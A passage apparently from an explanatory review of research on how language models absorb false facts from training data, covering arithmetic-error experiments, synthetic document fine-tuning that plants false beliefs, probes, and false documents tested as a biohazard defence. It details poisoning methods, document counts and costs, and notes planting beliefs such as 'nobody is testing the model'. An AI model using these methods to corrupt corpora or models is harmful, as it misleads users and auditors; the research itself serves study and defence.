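With four wrong solutions, the correct one made up a fifth of the training text but received 36.1% of the probability. If the remaining 63.9% were split evenly, each wrong solution would get about 16%, and the correct solution would be the most probable.

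Nothing ensured that the false medical articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another, so some may have acted like random errors, each pulling the model towards a different wrong claim. If errors in prose affect a model the way errors in these mathematics problems do, the same number of articles repeating one false claim would have done more damage to the model's answers about it. Nobody has tested this with the medical articles.

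### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors can also follow a pattern that is more complicated than a single false rule but not random. Krestnikov tested such errors in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten numbers from a fixed table, and a digit in the problem determined which number to add. For example, if 7 is added when the first number ends in 4, then 14 × 3 becomes 49 instead of 42. A model that learns the table and how the digit selects a number from it can predict the wrong answer.

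In harder versions, the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers added together. In another version, it depended on a calculation using all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this rule. All these versions used the same list of about 17 or 18 wrong answers, so the length of the list could not cause the differences between them. The table shows the correct answer's share on new problems, counting only solutions of equal length.

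| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | not run | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not run | not run |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not run | not run |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| One false rule (own list) | 49.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
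| No errors in the corpus | 97.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. This advantage over random errors didn't grow with model size in this range, so larger models are unlikely to filter out falsehoods because of their size alone.

It is less clear why the share fell below 50% with the one-digit pattern. The models still assigned more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong answer that the pattern selected. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability divided between those two. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the total, the selected wrong answer 23%, and the other wrong answers on the list the remaining third.

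Krestnikov gives two possible explanations. The models may have shifted towards the false system, or they may have been less sure of the correct answer. The second seems more likely, because a single false rule is at least as easy to predict as the one-digit pattern, yet the false rule's share stayed at 50%. But the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities, so they can't show which explanation is correct. The models with random errors and those with the one-digit pattern also trained on different problems, so they may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

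### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tried the comparison on ordinary prose from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. A program made false versions by replacing the names of people, places and other things. In the consistent version, it used the same replacement everywhere, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". In the random version, it picked a new replacement of the same kind each time. Krestnikov trained models with up to 86 million parameters on equal amounts of true and false text, then had them compare true and false versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

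With consistent replacements, the true paragraph won between 45.9% and 48.7% of pairs, so the models again showed no preference for the truth.

With random replacements, the true paragraph won about 70% of the time, but this column can't be interpreted as evidence of a preference for the truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced names, each with a huge number of possible replacements. A model that copied the training frequencies would spread the false half of its probability so thinly that the true paragraph would win nearly every time. Krestnikov also tried to calculate the true name's share of the probability in paragraphs with only one name, but the list had about 2,800 wrong answers, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name only 5.6%.

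The consistent replacements were also much more thorough than an ordinary falsehood. They changed "Paris" to "Tokyo" in every false paragraph, so half the corpus described a complete alternative world. If a few articles named Copenhagen as the capital of France, mentions of Paris everywhere else would be unchanged. The Wikipedia result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a single false fact in an otherwise accurate corpus.

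### Compression and the claims that Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. Correct solutions take few bits to store because they all follow from a few short rules, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so a model that favours whatever compresses best would not favour one over the other.

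This explanation makes a further prediction, that the longer a false rule is, the more the model should favour the truth. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test it, and neither supported it. One was the experiment with up to ten false rules, where the apparent effect came from mass splitting. The other used a single false rule of adjustable length:

$$\text{wrong product} = a \cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,]$$

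T is a table of L numbers, and the remainder when a is divided by L determines which of them to add. With L = 1 the rule always adds the same number, while with L = 64 the model has to store 64 numbers. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer's share against only the wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as L went from 1 to 64, as the compression account predicts. But its share against all the wrong answers that the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models hadn't learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over many wrong answers, which left less for the one in the corpus and raised the correct answer's share in the first comparison.

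Krestnikov therefore now treats compression as the motivation for the study rather than an established mechanism, though the word remains in the title. The revised paper also drops the first version's claims that models actively favour consistent errors and that the preference against random errors exists at every model size. The apparent preference for consistent errors turned out to be an effect of length.

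The experiment with adjustable rules also showed an exception to the main finding: models can sometimes filter out a consistent false rule. With L = 1, the false rule is completely consistent, has one wrong answer per problem and produces solutions of nearly equal length. Yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, with 62.6% in the smallest model and 55.6% in the largest.

Krestnikov did not measure what caused this result. Unlike the rules in the main experiment, this rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. The error may have been at a disadvantage because it didn't fit with the correct steps around it, as in the experiment with added checks, but nobody has tested this.

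These findings all come from a preprint by a single author, Krestnikov, who released the code and results of more than 500 training runs, so the work is easy to check. The main experiments used very small models. Krestnikov trained the models with more than a billion parameters only briefly, usually with two runs per condition, and makes no claims about commercial models.

### Clues from the source

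In these experiments, a true solution looked the same as a false one. Web text usually contains some clue to its source, and a model can learn which kinds of source to rely on.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group sources with similar habits into "personas". Health agencies and major newspapers tend to agree on facts and write in a similar style, so a model could learn to treat them as a single kind of truthful writer. It could then predict what such a writer would say about a new subject.

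To test the idea, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. On 164 questions about unrelated facts, an automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74% afterwards. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the figure from 39% to 10%. Alpaca could not have learned the answers to these questions from the training examples, so it must have learned something more general about how to answer.

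Some of that may have been specific to the test, since Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer to its questions. On a second set of questions, fine-tuning on correct answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, but fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 30.7%.

They also trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to named sources. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When some sources were truthful about every symbol, the models predicted that a new source that had been truthful about three symbols would be truthful about a fourth. When every source was truthful about some symbols and false about others, the models predicted that even the most truthful new source would be wrong about the fourth.

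The false meanings in this experiment were consistent rules, a kind of error that Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter out, but here each equation carried the name of its source. A model can evidently separate a consistent falsehood from the truth if it can identify the source, although it learns both and will repeat the falsehood when the prompt suggests an unreliable source. Joshi and colleagues made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, so their experiment doesn't cover errors that are harder to predict than the truth.

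Writing style can also be a clue. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them in different styles. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these biographies, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

| Styles compared | Facts on which the model favoured the first |
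|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Each fact had exactly one competing version, so the splitting of probability among several alternatives can't explain these preferences. The model also favoured the newspaper version when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't simply matching styles.

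Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style when texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspapers or the novels. When the neutral texts supported both equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novels nine times as often, the model favoured the novels. The model therefore prefers text that agrees with other text, and formal style matters only as a sign of that agreement.

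A model could also use the truth of one statement to predict the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. If half the pairs are true, a model that ignores the first statement can give the correct second one a probability of only about 50%, but it can raise this to nearly 100% if it detects that the first is true. The models learned an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. But "true" meant only the most frequent answer, and the false statements were random, so the result doesn't show that a model could detect a consistent falsehood.

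Ravfogel and colleagues also report that false statements in news articles occur together about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because labels like theirs normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would therefore count as containing two false statements.

These clues help a model only when false text looks different from true text. A planted article can imitate a reliable source, as the false medical articles imitated research papers. Models don't always use the clues well even when the source is visible. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two contradictory sources in a prompt and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but they did not do so consistently. However, the test covers how models read a prompt, not what they learn in training.

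### Filtering by training and by a curator

When a model gives a false answer less probability than its frequency in the corpus would suggest, the training objective has in effect partly filtered that answer out. A curator, the person or team that chooses the training documents, filters by removing documents before training, whereas the objective rewards the model for predicting every document in the corpus, including the false ones.

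A curator can also find errors using information from outside the corpus. Krestnikov verified the solutions with SymPy, a program for algebra. A curator could run the same program on the training text and delete every wrong solution, whether the error was random or followed a rule. So a consistent error may still be easy to remove even if the training objective doesn't correct it.

Without an outside check, a curator is in much the same position as the model, for example when reading the five matching articles about the Pear Lantern Fair. Krestnikov likewise notes that coordinated errors would evade filters that rely on diversity.

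Even an imperfect curator could change what the model learns by removing enough false documents to leave the correct ones in the majority. If a corpus has 60 documents that follow a false rule and 40 that are correct, removing half of the false ones leaves 30 false and 40 correct. Since Krestnikov's smallest models followed the majority, this might be enough for a model to learn the correct answer. However, no experiment tested a corpus in which correct documents outnumbered those following a consistent false rule.

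A curator could also increase a falsehood's influence. The Olmo 3 developers repeated some high-scoring documents, and a curator who does the same may repeat a well-written falsehood. If the falsehood reads like a newspaper report, the model might also give each copy more weight.

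## False facts taught through model-written documents

Krestnikov's models had learned no mathematics before training on the true and false solutions. A finished chat model has already learned a great deal, some of which may contradict a new falsehood. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, have tested whether such a model can still be taught one by training it on thousands of synthetic documents that all treat the same false fact as true. The models adopted most of the falsehoods, used them in new tasks and defended them in argument. The effect was weaker for falsehoods that contradict basic science.

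Some of these researchers plant a false fact, such as that nobody is testing the model, to see how the model behaves when it treats the fact as true. Others want a model with a known flaw so they can try out auditing methods. Neither group is trying to poison a public corpus. Their experiments also measure how far a planted fact spreads through a model's behaviour, which most of the poisoning studies did not.

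### One description, many documents

Researchers call the method synthetic document fine-tuning. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, begin with a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. A teacher model uses this description to list kinds of document that might mention the fact, then writes and revises many of each kind. The researchers train a second model on these documents as if they were additional pretraining text.

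The shared description keeps the documents consistent on far more than the four details fixed for Heritage Pie. It runs to several paragraphs and also covers the supporting evidence and the consequences. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false law of gravity, which might change the length of the year. The description can specify that length once, whereas a teacher model without it might give a different length in each document.

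A programming error provided an accidental test of how much this matters. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief in the planted facts. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that their program had not given the teacher model the description when it wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent and revision had been repairing them. After they fixed the error, revision helped only modestly.

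Slocum and colleagues tested the same point deliberately by having a Claude model revise a set of poor documents with different aims. The originals were vague and inconsistent and had unfilled placeholders. Belief rose substantially when the revision made the documents agree with the description or state the fact more directly. Making them more realistic raised belief much less.

Both results suggest that internal consistency helps a model learn a falsehood from ordinary prose. But a document can be inconsistent either because it gives a different invented cause for the same false event or because it states the truth. A teacher model without the description would fill the gaps from its own knowledge, so some drafts probably contained true statements. Revision may have helped by removing these rather than by making the false details agree, and neither experiment separates the two effects.

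Models apply a false fact more widely when the documents that teach it are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied the teacher model's writing tasks were. At one extreme, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to use the fact when a task didn't mention it. This is consistent with the doubt about Heritage Pie, that a model could have passed the quiz by associating the name with a few other words.

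The documents' apparent authority had little effect on belief, which hardly changed when the researchers replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones or removed them. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. Li and colleagues had found a clear preference for newspaper style over novel style, but each of their facts had a rival version in the other style. Here all the documents supported the same version, so style couldn't affect which of two versions the model learned.

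### Twelve facts and four measures

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false facts, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 40,000 documents. Four were altered versions of events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Four were altered versions of earlier events. For example, Saudi Arabia was the only bidder to host the 2034 football World Cup, but in the altered version it was one of twelve. The last four, which the researchers called egregiously false, included the claims that cakes should be baked at 450°F and that the answer to a sum depends on where in the world someone works it out.

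Two of the four measures used multiple-choice questions. One covered details of the false story, and the other offered the true and false versions as options. The third measure used open questions, and a language model judged which version each answer fitted better. In the fourth and strictest, the trained model received full descriptions of both versions and had to choose which was more likely to be true.

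Wang and colleagues conclude that the method works for all but the most implausible facts. Scores on the fourth measure fell steadily as the facts became less plausible.

The measures could also give conflicting results for a single fact. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. Under the planted inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the true description when shown both side by side.

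High scores for events after the cutoff need careful interpretation, because the unmodified model sometimes already preferred the false version on the multiple-choice comparison. The researchers had chosen newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so a false version in which nothing much happened could seem more likely. False claims about these events, like the Pear Lantern Fair example, also contradict nothing the model has learned.

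### Four classes of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues extended this work by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta chat model. They sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | Conflicting knowledge in the model |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None |
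| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on a closer look |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

They define belief depth as the degree to which a planted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and they test three parts of it. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. Robustness is whether the model maintains the fact under scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model's internal activations represent the planted claim the same way they represent true statements.

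The researchers also compared training on the documents with two quicker methods. The first put an instruction in the prompt. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive versions of it, and the researchers kept the best. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes a model's weights to replace one association, such as the link between France and Paris, with another.

### Using the fact and defending it

The planted fact never appeared in the generality tests. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the tests included writing a program for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in a commercial bakery, and making a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several guessed quantities) of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That spending depends on how fast ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run.

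Models trained on the documents used the planted facts in all three kinds of test, though they used egregious ones less in the practical tasks. The prompted models did about as well. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the others unchanged. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it is designed for short associations and Slocum and colleagues had to break a story of several paragraphs into single sentences. AlphaEdit may still work for one simple fact, such as a false capital.

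In the robustness tests, models prompted with a false claim behaved differently from models trained on documents that asserted it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the claim. The trained models regularly abandoned only the least plausible claims and mostly kept the rest, and some argued back with supporting details from the false description.

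Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, on six of the facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained these models to question their own knowledge, so a later model could do better.

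The planted facts took hold at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, both across three families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the experiments can't show how a current one would respond.

The scores also leave out answers that the judge found unclear. Suppose the judge set aside 40 of 100 answers, and 54 of the remaining 60 matched the false fact. The reported rate would be 90% rather than 54%. The scores also exclude refusals to answer open questions about events after the cutoff. The trained model refused about 20% of the time and the unmodified model about 50%.

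### What linear probes detected

A model could give false answers while its internal activations still marked them as false. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads them. (A direct probe, by contrast, is a question put to the model.) The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

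$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, w is the list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 2, the probe gives the statement an 88% probability of being true, and if it is −2, the probability is 12%.

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 questions about ordinary facts, with true and false answers. They then applied it to the planted facts and counted a success only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. The probe did both for most facts outside the egregious class. But it did the same for the prompted models, which had abandoned the claims under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting change.

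In a second, stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Slocum and colleagues call this an adversarial probe because it learns from examples of planted facts and can pick up any sign they share.

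The planted true facts are a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by recognising that a statement came from machine-written documents, true or not. With this control removed, the probe detected more of the false events before the cutoff but still missed all those after it.

The table compares the main results for document training. The paper presents most of the behavioural results in charts, so the second and third columns describe them in words.

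| Class | Uses the fact in other tasks | Finds the error when asked to criticise a text | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Usually | Seldom | Misses every fact |
| Before the cutoff | Usually | Seldom | Misses three facts of five |
| Subtle | Usually | Seldom | Detects the facts |
| Egregious | Less often | More often | Detects the facts |

The models used and defended the subtle false facts, yet a probe could still tell them from the truth. The models may represent these claims as false at some level. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the probe may instead have detected that the synthetic documents presented their subject as unexpected. They found that an adversarial probe relied on components of the activations linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The documents also used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did.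 The planted true facts might not fully control for this, since a writer has less reason to call a true and familiar fact surprising.

### Why basic science is harder to displace

Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Falsehoods with a higher initial probability tended to be easier to plant, and this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility on a ten-point scale predicted the results less well.

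The likely reason is that basic facts have many consequences that the model has also learned. Under an inverse-cube law, planets could not keep stable orbits, because a small disturbance would send them spiralling into the sun or off into space. The documents can explain away a few such conflicts, but they leave most of the model's knowledge of astronomy unchanged. Any of it can come up in a debate or in a full description of the real law. Whether Dustin Johnson joined a golf league has far fewer consequences. Krestnikov saw signs of the same weakness in small models when a regular false rule had to fit with other mathematics.

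Models also needed more text to adopt egregious facts. They typically began to adopt false facts between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff scored highly on direct questions, while scores for the egregious facts kept rising with more documents. For one egregious fact, the share of open answers that matched it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 distinct documents many times instead of using 40,000 once each. The same change made little difference to the more plausible facts.

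### Documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether developers could make false text harmless by labelling it. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and written to make a model believe something false. A longer version listed each false claim. Another said that the document was a fake from a country called Makebelievistan.

The labels weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The models could interpret the labels. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

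The training objective may explain this. Even when a short label precedes several hundred tokens that state a falsehood, a model has to learn the false claims to predict those tokens well. It could learn to make the claims only after such a label, but the experiment indicates that it mostly doesn't.

Labels probably weakened the model's belief in the egregious false facts because that belief was already fragile. The model had strong knowledge that contradicted those facts, so a label may have been enough to make it reject them. It had much less knowledge that contradicted a subtle claim about concrete.

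A model did not learn the false facts when the researchers trained it on chats instead of documents and began each chat with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. When they put the same instruction at the top of documents, it completely blocked only the egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the instruction directs the training towards how the model plays a role and away from how it normally answers.

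It is therefore better to delete a false document from a corpus than to label it. This result doesn't necessarily apply to fact-checking articles, which normally also explain what is true, whereas the text below the labels in these documents argued for the falsehood throughout.

### One model and ten thousand facts

Each fact in these experiments required its own training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact. They trained it on thousands of false facts, each put in a marked place in the prompt and followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. To test the model, they put new false facts in the same place and asked questions about them.

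An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B gave such answers 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The figure in an appendix for 100 facts is about 54%, so the 65% may include some answers that did mention the prompt. With either figure, the rate rose with the number of training facts, even though the model had never trained on the facts in the test.

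After two rounds of objections, the model still agreed with the prompt's false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the unmodified model. Models trained on documents about a single fact held on to it more often. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the false facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases, and mostly treated the fact as something it had been told.

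Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for using the facts without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, which matched that of single-fact training on some tests. They acknowledge that the reward is nearly the same as the measure, so the model may only have learned to leave out its source.

They also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations, using a Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. They counted how many of the top ten words at each point meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false fact in the prompt, the average count was 0.53 for the unmodified model and 0.01 for the trained one, about the same as for a true fact. But training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so some of the change may be a general loss of the signal.

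Training a model on one false fact can also make it more likely to classify fictional things as real, a side effect that may matter more for poisoned data. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, whether various things were real or fictional. For inventions that no model could have seen before, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average probability that the models assigned to their being real rose from 0.8% before training to 34% after. For famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, it rose from 0.2% to 6%. The models recognised real things as well as before.

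Training on confident text about one false thing made the models more likely to accept unrelated inventions. Similarly, the poisoned medical models produced more harmful text on topics that the false articles hadn't targeted. The single model trained on many facts kept more of its ability to tell real from invented, probably because it had learned to accept claims mainly from one place in the prompt. It gave the inventions a 12% probability.

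### Belief or a set of habits

"Belief" in these studies is shorthand for behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it loosely as behaving consistently with a fact across many contexts, and they note that it is unclear whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. One possible objection is that the tests measure separate behaviours, such as answering quizzes, writing oven programs and resisting an opponent, which need not share a cause or change together.

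Several results support the objection. The model that used the inverse-cube law in a calculation rejected it in a comparison. The prompted models passed the generality tests and the standard probe but abandoned the false facts in debate. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false description was true, and it scored well on the open and multiple-choice questions, so those measures evidently can't distinguish belief from role play. The model's score dropped when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. This test can therefore distinguish the two, at least when the instruction to scrutinise overrides the instruction to pretend.

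How far a planted fact spreads also varies between studies. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but changed unrelated ones too. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs more stable, but the planted fact did not always affect the related ones much.

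*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the models' sentiment on closely related questions but not distant ones, and it did not change their behaviour in practical tasks. The models trained by Slocum and colleagues did use planted facts in such tasks. The difference may be due to the subjects, because a planted oven temperature gives a definite answer to a practical question and a more negative view of the gig economy seldom does.

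The objection makes little difference to someone whose cake is ruined by a chatbot's baking advice, but it matters more to an auditor. A model that correctly rejects a false claim in one test may still rely on it in another, so a single test cannot show whether the training succeeded in planting a false fact.

### Cheap writing and easy conditions

The false medical articles did not show whether a teacher model could write thousands of documents that support each other. These experiments show that it can, at least well enough to change a model trained on them. Slocum and colleagues estimate that 40,000 documents on one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model. The Haiku documents cost a fifth of a cent each, the same as the medical articles, so making the documents agree added little or nothing to the cost.

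Models can also invent the false facts. Sutradhar and Roger used a Claude model to make up more than 10,000 of them in 31 fields, and other Claude models to write the descriptions and documents. When they compared different numbers of facts, their largest set had 100 documents on each of 10,000 facts, or a million in all.

The researchers could easily get the text into a model because they controlled the training. Slocum and colleagues mixed the 40,000 documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, so half of the documents supported the planted fact. The 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens, at about 500 tokens each. They would make up about 0.0003% of the main pretraining text of the Olmo 3 models, where they would compete with every true page on the subject. The researchers also trained the models on the false documents last, so no later training weakened the effect.

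This concentration left traces that an auditor could find. The models sometimes brought up the planted subject in unrelated answers, and mixing in web pages reduced this but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted fact. The traces might be fainter in a model trained on a corpus where the false documents were rare, but nobody has tested these methods on such a model.

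Neither Wang and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues ran their documents through a real data pipeline, so the experiments show how the text affects a model trained on it, but not how much of the text would pass the filters. Unmodified Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the versions that carried a warning, and it still adopted the claims when it trained on them. A judge asked whether the documents looked machine-written might have rejected many of them, along with legitimate synthetic text.

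## False documents that failed to overwrite hazardous knowledge

If thousands of model-written documents can teach a model a false fact, a developer might use such documents to teach it wrong answers on a dangerous subject, so that it can't help someone do harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They first removed hazardous material from the training data, which worked well. Adding false documents brought no convincing further benefit and often raised the models' scores on the knowledge the researchers wanted to suppress.

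### Why plant falsehoods as a defence

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. According to O'Brien and colleagues, such training consistently undoes existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, argues that a model that never learned a hazardous subject is unlikely to help much with it, even with no safeguards left.

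O'Brien and colleagues expected a false belief to offer more protection than a gap in the model's knowledge. A model with a wrong answer may have to unlearn it before learning the right one, which a model with no answer can learn from the first text that gives it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues had already reported a small success with this kind of defence.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected text. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. A weaker filter used a classifier in the second stage to keep some of the harmless documents that the list would have removed.

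### Two false versions of the same papers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produced the false documents by rewriting 24,453 scientific papers that the creators of a biology test had collected as sources of relevant knowledge. It rewrote them in two ways. The weakly corrupted version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The strongly corrupted version changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in school-level biology.

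After applying the strong filter, O'Brien and colleagues mixed each version into the last 50 billion tokens of a separate model's training data. The original papers contain about 150 million tokens. If the rewritten papers were equally long and each model trained on them once, they made up about 0.3% of the tokens in this stage.

The test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to biological threats. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other, a cloze test, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, after a correction for length.

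They also tested whether the knowledge could return. In the most demanding test, they fine-tuned the models on the original, accurate papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

### Results

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

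Filtering alone lowered the cloze scores to about the level of guessing and hardly affected general ability. Fine-tuning on the papers raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed below the unfiltered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that adding false documents improved on filtering alone. Models trained with the false documents relearned the subject slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Under all the other attacks, the documents gave no improvement and sometimes made the models less resistant. The scores for the false documents are reported only in charts.

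The small effects in either direction may be noise. The researchers trained one model on each false version, and the random error on a score from 868 questions is about 1.6 points. The strong-filter model scores 35.4% in one of the paper's tables and 34.7% in another. But noise this small could not hide a large benefit.

The cloze score also had little room to fall, because the strong filter had already lowered it to 24.4%. A model that adopted every false claim might still score about 25%, since the claims need not match any of the wrong options. Both models with false documents had the strong filter, so the experiment mostly tested whether falsehoods slow relearning. It provides little evidence about whether false documents can overwrite knowledge a model already has.

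### Errors that did not add up

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents failed to teach coherent false beliefs because the teacher model rewrote each paper separately. If a model rewrote cookbooks this way, one might give a baking temperature of 450°F for a cake, another 250°F for the same cake, and a third the right temperature but the wrong amount of flour. A model trained on them would have no single false answer to learn.

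Earlier experiments make this plausible. Documents written from a shared description taught false facts better when they agreed with that description, and Krestnikov's larger models gave random errors less probability than the errors' frequency would suggest. But O'Brien and colleagues don't report asking their models about the false claims, so it is unclear whether the models adopted any.

Incoherent errors could explain why the false documents failed to overwrite hazardous knowledge, but not why measured knowledge often rose.

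A shortage of documents per claim could have caused the same failure. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Here, each version contained one rewriting of each paper, so many false claims may have appeared only once or twice. The experiment can't separate the effect of this shortage from that of incoherence between the papers.

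### True words in false documents

A model can still learn a great deal that is true from a false paper, because the paper uses the subject's vocabulary, mentions related things together and may leave most of the background intact. Someone reading a cookbook with the wrong oven temperature still learns that cakes contain flour and go in an oven. The filter had removed documents for containing the subject's terms, and the rewritten papers presumably reintroduced many of those terms.

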